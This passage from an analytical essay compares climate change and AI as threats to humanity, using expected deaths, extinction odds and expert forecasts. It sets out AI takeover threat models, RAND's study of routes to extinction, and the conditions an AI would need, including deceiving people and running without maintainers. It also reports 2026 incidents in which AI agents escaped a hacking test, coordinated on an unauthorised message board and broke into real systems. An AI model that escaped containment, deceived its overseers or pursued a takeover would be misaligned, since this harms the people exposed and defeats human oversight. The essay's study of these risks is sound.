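80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is more optimistic than Pearce and Parncutt in its profile *Climate change*. It considers more than a billion early deaths extremely unlikely, even in the worst 1% of scenarios. Pearce and Parncutt expected a billion deaths from 2°C of warming, which the world will probably pass. They therefore disagree about how much harm ordinary warming does, and better temperature forecasts would not resolve this.

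Most of the expected deaths from climate change probably come from warming of 2–4°C, because warming in that range is likely. A one in a thousand chance of warming severe enough to starve six billion people would add six million expected deaths, less than a tenth of Bressler's total of 83 million. The chance would have to be about 1.4% to add as many deaths as that total. Almost all the chance of direct extinction, however, comes from warming well above 4°C.

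### What would have to happen for everyone to die

The most extreme climate outcome would be a runaway greenhouse effect, which would leave the Earth's surface too hot for anything to live on. Water vapour traps heat, so if the oceans got hot enough, evaporation would warm the planet and cause more evaporation. Something like this probably happened on Venus, where the surface is now 462°C.

To cause a runaway greenhouse effect, people would have to release far more carbon than they can probably dig up. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found for recoverable fossil fuels is 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon, which would raise carbon dioxide to about 2,000 parts per million. Halstead put the threshold for a runaway effect at 3,000 or more. The science writer Mark Lynas has suggested it could still happen if people burned enormous amounts of fuel, the climate contained strong feedbacks that nobody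 has found, and the Sun kept brightening. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, concluded in 2009 that people had virtually no chance of causing it.

A moist greenhouse is a milder version in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the oceans slowly escape into space. This would take hundreds of millions of years, which 80,000 Hours finds reassuring. It is only partly reassuring, because people would face the heat long before the oceans were gone. Kemp thought that recent cloud models gave the idea some support, though he cautioned that they rest on many assumptions.

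### Losing the clouds

Low, flat clouds called stratocumulus cover large parts of the oceans and reflect sunlight. In one model, they break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8°C to the 6–7°C of warming that would already have happened. Many scientists consider the model too simple, but there is no consensus.

This could end humanity only if people burned much of the recoverable fuel, the model were roughly right, and the resulting heat or hunger killed everyone. Kemp wrote in 2023 that the world could approach the necessary concentration by 2100. That now looks much less likely, since emissions from 2024 to 2100 in the new high scenario are half those in the old worst case. One expert told 80,000 Hours that 13°C of warming would probably kill hundreds of millions of people (a few per cent of humanity) through drought and failing farms.

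### Lethal heat

Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is too hot and humid, and even a healthy person resting in the shade then dies within hours. At 12°C of warming, according to 80,000 Hours, most of the land where people now live would have at least a few days a year that are too hot to survive. At 13°C, people could not work outdoors for most of the year in the tropics, or for about half the year in regions that are now temperate.

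Heat alone would kill everyone only if it became lethal everywhere and people had no cooled buildings. Toby Ord pointed out that even 20°C of warming would leave some coasts and mountains cool enough to survive in. Baum cautioned that those places might have poor soil, steep ground or too little rain for crops. People might also die out even if survival were possible.

Lynas surveyed the places that would remain liveable at 5°C of warming and found few good options. Kemp says Lynas concluded that warming of 5–6°C or more could lead to extinction, but Baum quotes him as saying extinction is "unlikely" even with the heat expected at 5°C. The two accounts are compatible if Lynas was more worried about warming above 5°C, or about ecosystems collapsing, than about the heat at 5°C.

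Rising seas would not cause human extinction. If all the polar ice melted, the seas would rise by around 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry. The ice would also take centuries to melt.

### The failure of farming everywhere

Everyone would starve only if harvests failed on every continent for longer than stored food lasted and survivors could not live by fishing, herding or growing food indoors. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate. Halstead estimated that even 9.5°C, close to the most he thought people could cause by burning all recoverable fossil fuel, would not destroy farming worldwide.

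Halstead expected total food production at 4°C of warming to be higher than today's, because better seeds, fertiliser and machinery have raised harvests for decades. Extra carbon dioxide also helps some plants grow, and warmth lengthens the growing season in cold places. Richards and colleagues reached a much worse result partly because they ruled out new cropland as an adaptation. Halstead's forecast depends on adaptation continuing, which requires peace, trade and money to invest in farms.

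A collapse of ecosystems might make farming harder, but it would directly reduce food production less than many people suppose. 80,000 Hours cites models in which farm output falls by only about 10% if all pollinating insects disappear. Staple grains such as wheat and rice do not need insect pollination. Pests, disease and exhausted soil could do further damage, and nobody has properly studied what would happen if all three worsened together.

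### The case that extinction is very unlikely

Nineteen experts reviewed Halstead's report, which grew out of research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead built several models of extinction through direct effects and struggled to get the chance above 1 in 100,000, however far ahead he looked. His best guess for the chance of existential catastrophe through indirect effects, mainly war between great powers, was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

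Halstead based part of his case on the distant past. In the mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, the Earth was around 20°C warmer than before industrialisation, without an unusual number of extinctions. About 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years, and again most land species survived. Much earlier, at the end of the Permian period, volcanic eruptions released huge amounts of carbon dioxide, and about 90% of marine species died out. Halstead blamed those extinctions on conditions peculiar to that era, including the joining of the continents into one landmass.

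The warm periods are good evidence that a hot Earth can support plenty of life, but weaker evidence about a sudden change, since even the fast warming 56 million years ago took thousands of years. Kemp answered that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, according to a 2021 analysis. But a mass extinction need not include humans. People can store food, build shelters and move between climates, and they already live in both the Arctic and the Sahara.

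80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change directly causes extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000. It guesses that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher, something like 1 in 10,000. Its argument about physical routes to extinction is fairly detailed, but the step to the indirect estimate is weak, because the chance that warming helps start a nuclear war has no fixed relation to the chance that it makes the planet too hot to live on. An earlier edition of the profile gave 1 in 10,000 for the direct risk and 1 in 1,000 for the indirect one, so the estimates have changed a great deal even though the general conclusion has not.

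### The case that nobody knows

Kemp agrees that no single hazard is likely to kill everyone, but thinks researchers have dismissed climate change too early. He accuses Ord and MacAskill of answering easier questions. Ord asked whether the direct effects of climate change would make the whole Earth uninhabitable and concluded that they would not. MacAskill asked whether warming would make large-scale farming impossible. People could die out even if the Earth were still habitable, and civilisation could collapse even if farming were still possible.

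He writes that "we do not know" whether climate change or wider ecological damage could lead to human extinction, and he says the same of every other suspected cause. He imagines a case in which 4°C of warming, a failed attempt to cool the planet, nuclear war and an escaped smallpox virus together kill everyone, although people might have survived any one of them. He also notes that fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern 3°C or more, although most IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least that much by 2100. A lack of known routes to extinction could therefore partly reflect how little researchers have studied such high warming.

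Baum supported this by comparing extreme heat with nuclear winter, which researchers readily accept as a possible global catastrophe even though people might survive the cold with indoor heating. People might likewise survive extreme heat with air conditioning, but that possibility should not rule it out as a global catastrophe either.

Kemp is right that a habitable planet does not guarantee survivors, but habitability matters more for extinction than he allows, because a few hundred or a few thousand people in one favourable place might be enough to continue the species. To cause extinction directly, climate change would have to kill everyone in Patagonia, Tasmania and Siberia as well as in the tropics. Kemp's objection is stronger against MacAskill's confidence about civilisation, because civilisation needs working trade and government as well as fertile land. It is also a reason to doubt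 precise probabilities for chains of events that nobody has modelled.

### Ord's one in a thousand

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He examined the known physical routes, including runaway warming and heat stress, and found none likely to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He based the figure on his overall judgement rather than a model, and allowed for mechanisms that scientists have not discovered. He recognised that climate change might contribute to a catastrophe with several causes but, as Baum observed, did not analyse that possibility in detail.

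Kemp called the number largely baseless. He also thought Ord was estimating the risk to something that nobody could yet define. Ord had defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but proposed that people should decide what that potential is only after they had made themselves safe.

David Thorstad made the opposite complaint, that Ord's figure is far too high. Ord's own search gives this some support. If each known route to extinction looks close to impossible, most of the 1 in 1,000 must come from unknown ones, and the possibility of an unknown mechanism is no reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100,000. But Ord's search is only as reliable as the research behind it, and Kemp had shown that little of that research covers the hottest scenarios.

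The two complaints are partly compatible. Thorstad could be right that the direct risk is far below 1 in 1,000, and Kemp that the indirect risk is too poorly understood to quantify. Ord's figure also covers a permanent collapse with survivors, so even if it were correct, the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

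## AI on both measures

Most of the probability in forecasts of climate deaths lies well below 10% of humanity. Many people who fear AI, by contrast, expect it to kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. If they are right, AI scores nearly the same on both measures, since a 5% chance that everyone dies is both a 5% chance of extinction and an expected loss of 5% of humanity.

AI's scores on the two measures differ if it might also kill a tenth or half of humanity. Comparing AI with climate change therefore requires estimating both the probability that things go wrong and the likely death tolls if they do.

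### Why the toll might be all or nothing

A capable AI system whose goals conflicted with human survival could change its plan in response to what people did to survive, and return for anyone it had missed. A drought does not react in this way. If farmers dig deeper wells, some of them survive, and the wells don't make the drought worse.

People would react too, which makes a middling death toll less likely. If an AI system killed a hundred million people, the other eight billion would try to shut it down, and a capable system would predict that. Either people would stop it early, when relatively few had died, or they would lose the armies, hospitals and factories that had kept the toll down. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Survivors might build a second superintelligence (an AI far more capable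 than people at almost everything) that could become a serious rival to the first.

The argument for extinction by a hostile AI has four premises:

- Somebody builds AI systems capable enough to overpower humanity.
- The goals of those systems conflict with human survival.
- The systems gain the means to take control.
- Once in control, they have reason to kill everyone, or do so as a side effect.

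The chance of extinction by this route is the product of the four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. Suppose the first three are 80%, 40% and 40%, figures invented for illustration. The chance that hostile AI takes control is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 12.8%. The chance of extinction is also 12.8% if that AI would certainly kill everyone, but falls to 3.2% if there is only a 25% chance that it would.

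### Systems that could overpower people

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Other participants forecast when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

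Developers now speak as if the first premise will soon be true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that AI models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Many researchers also expect AI to help design its successors, each better at designing the next, which could make progress very fast and hard to follow.

An AI could be better than people at most tasks and still be unable to defeat them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review published before the summer's incidents, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists what these systems would have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down. Some of these abilities are also commercially useful, since an AI agent has to be good at long-term planning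 to run a long project by itself.

### Goals that conflict with human survival

Early in 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would have to want to kill people, which would require it to have wants. He now considers his arguments from that period to be among the first that come to mind, and ones that already have well-known answers. The usual answer to this one is that a system can pursue a target without wanting anything in the human sense, just as a chess program captures pieces that stand in its way without feeling any desire to win.

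The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would seek control and resources because these help with almost any large goal. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper on how organisations picture the future of AI, quotes MIRI's prediction that such a system would act to ["disempower and wipe out humanity"]. MIRI says this could happen directly or as a side effect.

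MIRI's argument is strongest for a system with an open-ended goal, such as producing as much of something as possible. A system that only had to finish one task by a deadline would have much less to gain from controlling the world. It might also do better by trading with people than by fighting them, especially while people could still win.

Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI system's goals will be safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence (making its goals match what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. This is good evidence that the problem is unsolved, but weaker evidence that a conflict is likely, because a system could turn out to be safe even if nobody knew how to ensure it.

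### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, wrote that he proposed the project because he was sceptical. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

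The team then tried to prove itself wrong by examining whether an AI could kill everyone by exploiting nuclear weapons, disease or the climate. It did not ask whether an AI would try, and it did not count a collapse of society that left survivors.

RAND researchers expected that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would leave survivors. They were more worried about disease. They thought a deliberate attack with several pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but that communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction but "cannot rule out the possibility".

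The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Accelerating ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could still live somewhere, even if only at the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and secretly releasing huge amounts of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, although AI's part in it was unclear.

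In every scenario, the researchers concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The last condition is a serious obstacle at present. An AI that killed most people would lose the workers who keep its power stations and data centres running, and it would still have to find the survivors. Vermeer nevertheless thought developers could plausibly create an AI that met all four conditions, even unintentionally. He concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely out of the question.

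The RAND study is better evidence about a sudden attack than about what might follow a takeover. An AI that attacked a world still run by people would have to hide, act quickly and rely on human workers. If AI already controlled armies and factories, and robots maintained the machines, it would have little need to hide or hurry. Most of RAND's conditions would then be met before the killing began. The study therefore supports doubts about the third premise but provides less evidence about the fourth.

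### Remote people and indifferent machines

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued that an AI able to kill everyone might have no reason to, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer by the educational site AISafety.info. Many people live in deserts, on small islands and in other remote places. Finding them would take a lot of resources, and an AI would gain little from it because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

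AISafety.info replies that an AI could kill these people without looking for them. A superintelligence with uncontested control might expand its industry until it ran short of energy and matter. It might cover the land with factories and power plants, heat the planet with their waste, or take the planet apart for raw materials. Living somewhere remote protects people from a bomb or a virus, but not from losing the air and crops they depend on.

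This reply partly answers RAND's claim that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. RAND considered deliberate uses of three known threats in today's world, while AISafety.info describes the environmental effects of a much larger machine economy that people no longer control. Both could be right, in which case extinction would require intent today but not once such an economy existed.

The reply assumes that the AI cares nothing for human life. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a very small amount of concern might be enough for the AI to spare people. Keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI might have picked up some concern for people during training. Greenblatt also suggested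 that other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it for sparing humans.

Yudkowsky responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity because it would give up so little by doing so in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by leaving it that light. But Yudkowsky compares asking for it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. He is right that the smallness of a request is no reason to grant it. However, billionaires do give small fractions of their wealth to causes they care about, so the comparison leaves open whether an AI would care about humanity at all.

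Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that an AI in control would have at least a little motivation to keep people alive. He put the chance that this would not be enough at about 20%, since the AI might, for example, be too impatient to accept a delay or be competing with other AIs that would not slow down. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the AI has this motivation and that it is enough. A reader who commented on the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight motivation at no more than 10–15%.

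People could also die in the takeover itself, before the AI had any industry to expand. Greenblatt thought this might kill almost nobody or a majority of people. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because it would have more to fear from human resistance. Combining all the causes, he estimated a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes control. If extinction did not follow, he expected about 35% of people to die on average:

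(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

He rounded this to 50%. The table applies his estimates to the invented 12.8% chance of a takeover.

| What follows a takeover | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone certainly dies | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Greenblatt's estimates | 3.2% | 6.4% |

On Greenblatt's figures, AI's expected share of humanity killed is twice its chance of extinction, so AI is not an all-or-nothing danger. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he counted as deaths some cases in which an AI drastically alters people without their consent. The individual figures deserve little trust, but they point to a weakness in the all-or-nothing argument. The struggle for control might well end in complete victory for one side, but an AI that won would not necessarily kill everyone.

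### Extinction without a hostile machine

The four premises describe only one way AI could end humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, means to kill. Its five classes cover deaths that nobody intends and deaths intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by the AI itself. Jacob Tsimerman is the mathematician whose new institute Gowers agreed to advise.

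Only the last class requires an AI that aims to kill people. In the scenario without intent, people gradually hand the economy and politics to machines, until farming is no longer profitable and people have too little influence to restore it. States might also rely on automated weapons that escalate a war faster than leaders can stop it. Making AI systems obedient would do little to prevent deaths in a war between states, because obedient weapons would follow their governments' orders.

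The classification is exhaustive because any killing either has an intention behind it or does not, so it is useful for checking whether a safety plan has missed something. But it is not evidence that any of the possibilities is likely, and Critch and Tsimerman gave no probabilities. They also included events that kill "almost all" humans, which could leave enough survivors for the species to recover.

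Critch and Tsimerman used a broader idea of intent than RAND did. If a government means to destroy an enemy and the war kills nearly everyone, they call the result intentional, even though nobody wanted extinction. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody was seeking it. A war that accidentally killed everyone would contradict that conclusion, but one that killed 95% of people would not.

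### AI disasters that most people survive

Many plausible AI disasters would kill large numbers of people without threatening the species. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes several ways AI could cause or worsen a war. It could speed up weapons development and make rival powers believe whoever wins the race will dominate the future. It could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems could also miscalculate, or undermine the deterrence that now keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

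Criminals or terrorists could use AI to design pathogens or to attack power and water systems. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI's failed attempt to take control might also kill many people, and that the danger grows if there are many rogue systems, since only one has to benefit from mass death.

These disasters raise the expected share killed but add little or nothing to the chance of extinction. For example, a 4% chance that AI helps cause a war that kills a tenth of humanity adds about 32 million expected deaths. An estimate of extinction risk therefore understates the expected deaths from AI.

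### Whether AI is the hazard

In September 2026 the researcher Sebastian Benthall complained that nobody had properly defined the danger. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost, here every human life. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard could destroy those lives. But "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, since the word covers everything from spam filters to autonomous agents. Benthall preferred a description by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who attributes the danger to unsupervised agents that work for long periods with dangerous tools. Benthall still wanted to know how long the agents would work and how dangerous the tools would be.

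He also noted that the killer in these stories is usually a virus or a nuclear weapon. If someone could design a deadly virus with AI, someone could probably design it a little later without it. He therefore thought anyone worried should demand better public health institutions and nuclear disarmament, and rely on scientists who study those subjects.

But even a short delay can matter a great deal, because it gives people time to prepare vaccines and other defences. The objection also works better against misuse than against loss of control, because stronger defences against disease would stop a terrorist who had only a virus, but a hostile superintelligence could look for another method.

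Benthall recognised that domination by AI is a separate danger and asked for evidence that people would be vulnerable to it. Human societies are diverse and resilient, and AI systems need chips and electricity that people could cut off. He wanted researchers to study those supply chains and the history of attempts at domination. Such work could improve estimates for the third premise, which now depend mostly on general argument.

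### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of expert opinion on these dangers, by Grace and colleagues, dates from autumn 2023. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

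The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected machines to take control and leave everyone alive could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The results therefore do not measure the probability of extinction alone, and they do not estimate the share of humanity that would be killed. Grace and colleagues also warned that their participants were experts in AI research but not necessarily in forecasting.

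Prominent individuals disagree even more widely. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They do not all mean the same thing by doom. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

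### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. His former colleague Hubinger agreed with him in public. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

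Only Hubinger gave a probability for extinction itself, above 10% within ten years. Marks combined extinction with other outcomes, much as the survey had. Benthall asked what could possibly be similarly bad to extinction. Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. None of them estimated how many people AI might kill if it did not kill everyone.

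Critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their value and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the better criticism that Coxon gave no documents or specific examples of negligence and named no project that a regulator could stop. The journalist Ian Krietzberg also observed that Coxon had revealed only what was already public.

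Insiders have some relevant knowledge because they see models before the public does. The concern also goes well beyond three people. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). However, people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and working with a model doesn't give anyone experience of a takeover. The statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but they add little evidence for any particular probability.

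### What the 2026 break-outs show

The July letter came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test would score them.

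Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems in four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. PBS reported that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

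The incidents are most relevant to the second premise. They show that capable agents will sometimes pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, at other people's expense. This supports part of what Yudkowsky and MIRI have long predicted. But the agents were trying to do well in a test, and the findings don't suggest that they wanted to harm anyone or stay in power.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission and got past real computer defences, which makes it harder to believe that developers can contain a dangerous system. But breaking into a website is far easier than meeting RAND's conditions. The agents did not have to control factories or survive without human maintainers, and their developers were able to stop the tests.

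The break-outs provide almost no evidence about the fourth premise, because no AI system has ever been in a position to decide whether humanity lives. They therefore shouldn't change the view of someone who thought an AI in control would spare most people. But a takeover now looks somewhat more possible, so anyone who already thought one likely to end in extinction has reason to be more worried after 2026. The break-outs killed nobody, so they don't add to a count of deaths.

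## When the order of the two dangers changes

One formula can combine the deaths a danger would cause with the future it might destroy:

expected loss = expected share killed + *F* × chance of non-recovery

The chance of non-recovery is the probability that humanity never regains its former prospects, either because everyone dies or because the survivors never rebuild. *F* is the value of the future that humanity would then lose, in units of the present population's lives. If *F* is 10, losing that future is ten times as bad as the deaths of all eight billion people now alive.

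When *F* is zero, the formula ranks dangers only by the expected share of humanity killed. As *F* grows, the second term matters more, until the formula ranks dangers almost entirely by their chance of non-recovery. This is nearly the same as ranking them by their chance of extinction, but it also includes permanent collapses that leave survivors.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose climate change has a 10% chance of killing 20% of humanity, and a 0.01% total chance of leaving humanity unable to recover. AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody.

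| | Expected share killed | Chance of non-recovery | Expected loss if *F* = 0 | Expected loss if *F* = 1 | Expected loss if *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 2% | 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% | 2.1% |
| AI | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 11% |

Climate change leads by 2% to 1% when *F* is zero. The expected loss from AI grows much faster as *F* rises, and the two dangers tie when:

2% + (*F* × 0.01%) = 1% + (*F* × 1%)

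*F* = (2 − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01

With these figures, AI ranks first for anyone who thinks losing the future would be clearly worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives correspond to an *F* of about 1.25 million. In Thorstad's model, if each century contains roughly as many lives as there are people today, a 20% risk of extinction per century gives an *F* of only about 4, which still puts AI first. Someone with a strict person-affecting view sets *F* at zero and ranks climate change first.

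If AI's chance of killing everyone is 10% instead of 1%, AI ranks first even if the future counts for nothing, because the expected share of humanity killed is 10% for AI and 2% for climate change. A larger *F* widens the gap. If AI's chance is 0.005%, climate change has both the higher expected share killed and the higher chance of extinction, so it ranks first at any value of *F*.

### The rule

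If AI would kill either everyone or nobody, its expected share killed and its chance of non-recovery both equal the probability that it kills everyone. The order can then change with *F* only if that probability is below climate change's expected share killed and above climate change's chance of non-recovery. In the example, it must lie between 0.01% and 2%. The value of *F* at which the order changes is:

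*F* = (climate's expected share killed − AI's probability) ÷ (AI's probability − climate's chance of non-recovery)

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Which danger leads |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | Climate change at every *F* |
| 0.02% | AI once *F* passes 198 |
| 0.1% | AI once *F* passes 21 |
| 0.5% | AI once *F* passes 3.1 |
| 1% | AI once *F* passes 1.01 |
| 1.5% | AI once *F* passes 0.34 |
| 3% | AI at every *F* |

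Two people who accept the climate figures and agree that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone will rank the two dangers in the same order, even if they disagree about whether unborn people matter. That disagreement affects the ranking only if they put AI's probability between the two limits, and it matters most near the lower limit, where *F* has to be large.

If AI could kill some people without killing everyone, the order of the two dangers changes with *F* only if one has the higher expected share of humanity killed and the other has the higher chance that humanity never recovers.

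### The Oxford survey of 2008

Experts have long ranked AI and nuclear war in a different order depending on the death toll. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The table shows four of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
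|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Nuclear war ranked above AI for a billion deaths (10% against 5%) but below it for extinction (1% against 5%). The median estimate for AI was 5% for both outcomes, as one would expect from people who thought that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

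A higher chance of killing a billion people does not guarantee a higher expected share killed, however. Suppose that nuclear wars that kill at least a billion people, but leave survivors, kill a quarter of humanity on average. Leaving out smaller disasters, the expected shares are:

- Nuclear war: (9% × 25%) + (1% × 100%) = 3.25%
- AI: 5% × 100% = 5%

On that assumption, AI leads at every *F*, even though nuclear war is twice as likely to kill a billion people.

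Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about climate change, although several participants suggested climate disasters when invited to name other risks. The survey was informal, and its participants had all chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

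### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more thorough exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table combines median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the institute's later summary of the AI forecasts.

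| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% from AI and 20% from any cause. The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

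This time the order probably does change with *F*. Suppose again that catastrophes with survivors kill a quarter of humanity on average:

- Nuclear war: (3.926% × 25%) + 0.074% ≈ 1.06%
- AI: (1.75% × 25%) + 0.38% ≈ 0.82%

If extinction is the only way humanity fails to recover, AI ranks above nuclear war once *F* passes about 0.8. This threshold assumes that catastrophes with survivors kill a quarter of people on average. If they killed less than about 14%, AI would rank higher even when *F* is zero.

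The organisers did not ask how likely human-caused climate change was to kill a tenth of humanity, and the totals give only a rough upper limit. Subtracting the superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war from their 9% total leaves about 3% for everything else, including pandemics and climate change, but medians from separate questions may not sum to the overall median. The five-year limit also excludes most of the deaths that climate change would cause gradually.

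The participants were not a random sample of informed people. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in the part of the tournament he saw. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with.

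Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

The forecasts behind the medians also vary widely. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the fifth percentile of the tournament's forecasts for extinction by AI was about one in a million, and the ninety-fifth was 37%. With the climate figures from the illustrative example, climate change would rank first at every *F* under the lower forecast, and AI would under the higher one.

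### Metaculus on climate change and AI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has hosted questions about both dangers since 2018. Its Ragnarök series defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. Near-extinction also requires a fall of at least 95% within 25 years.

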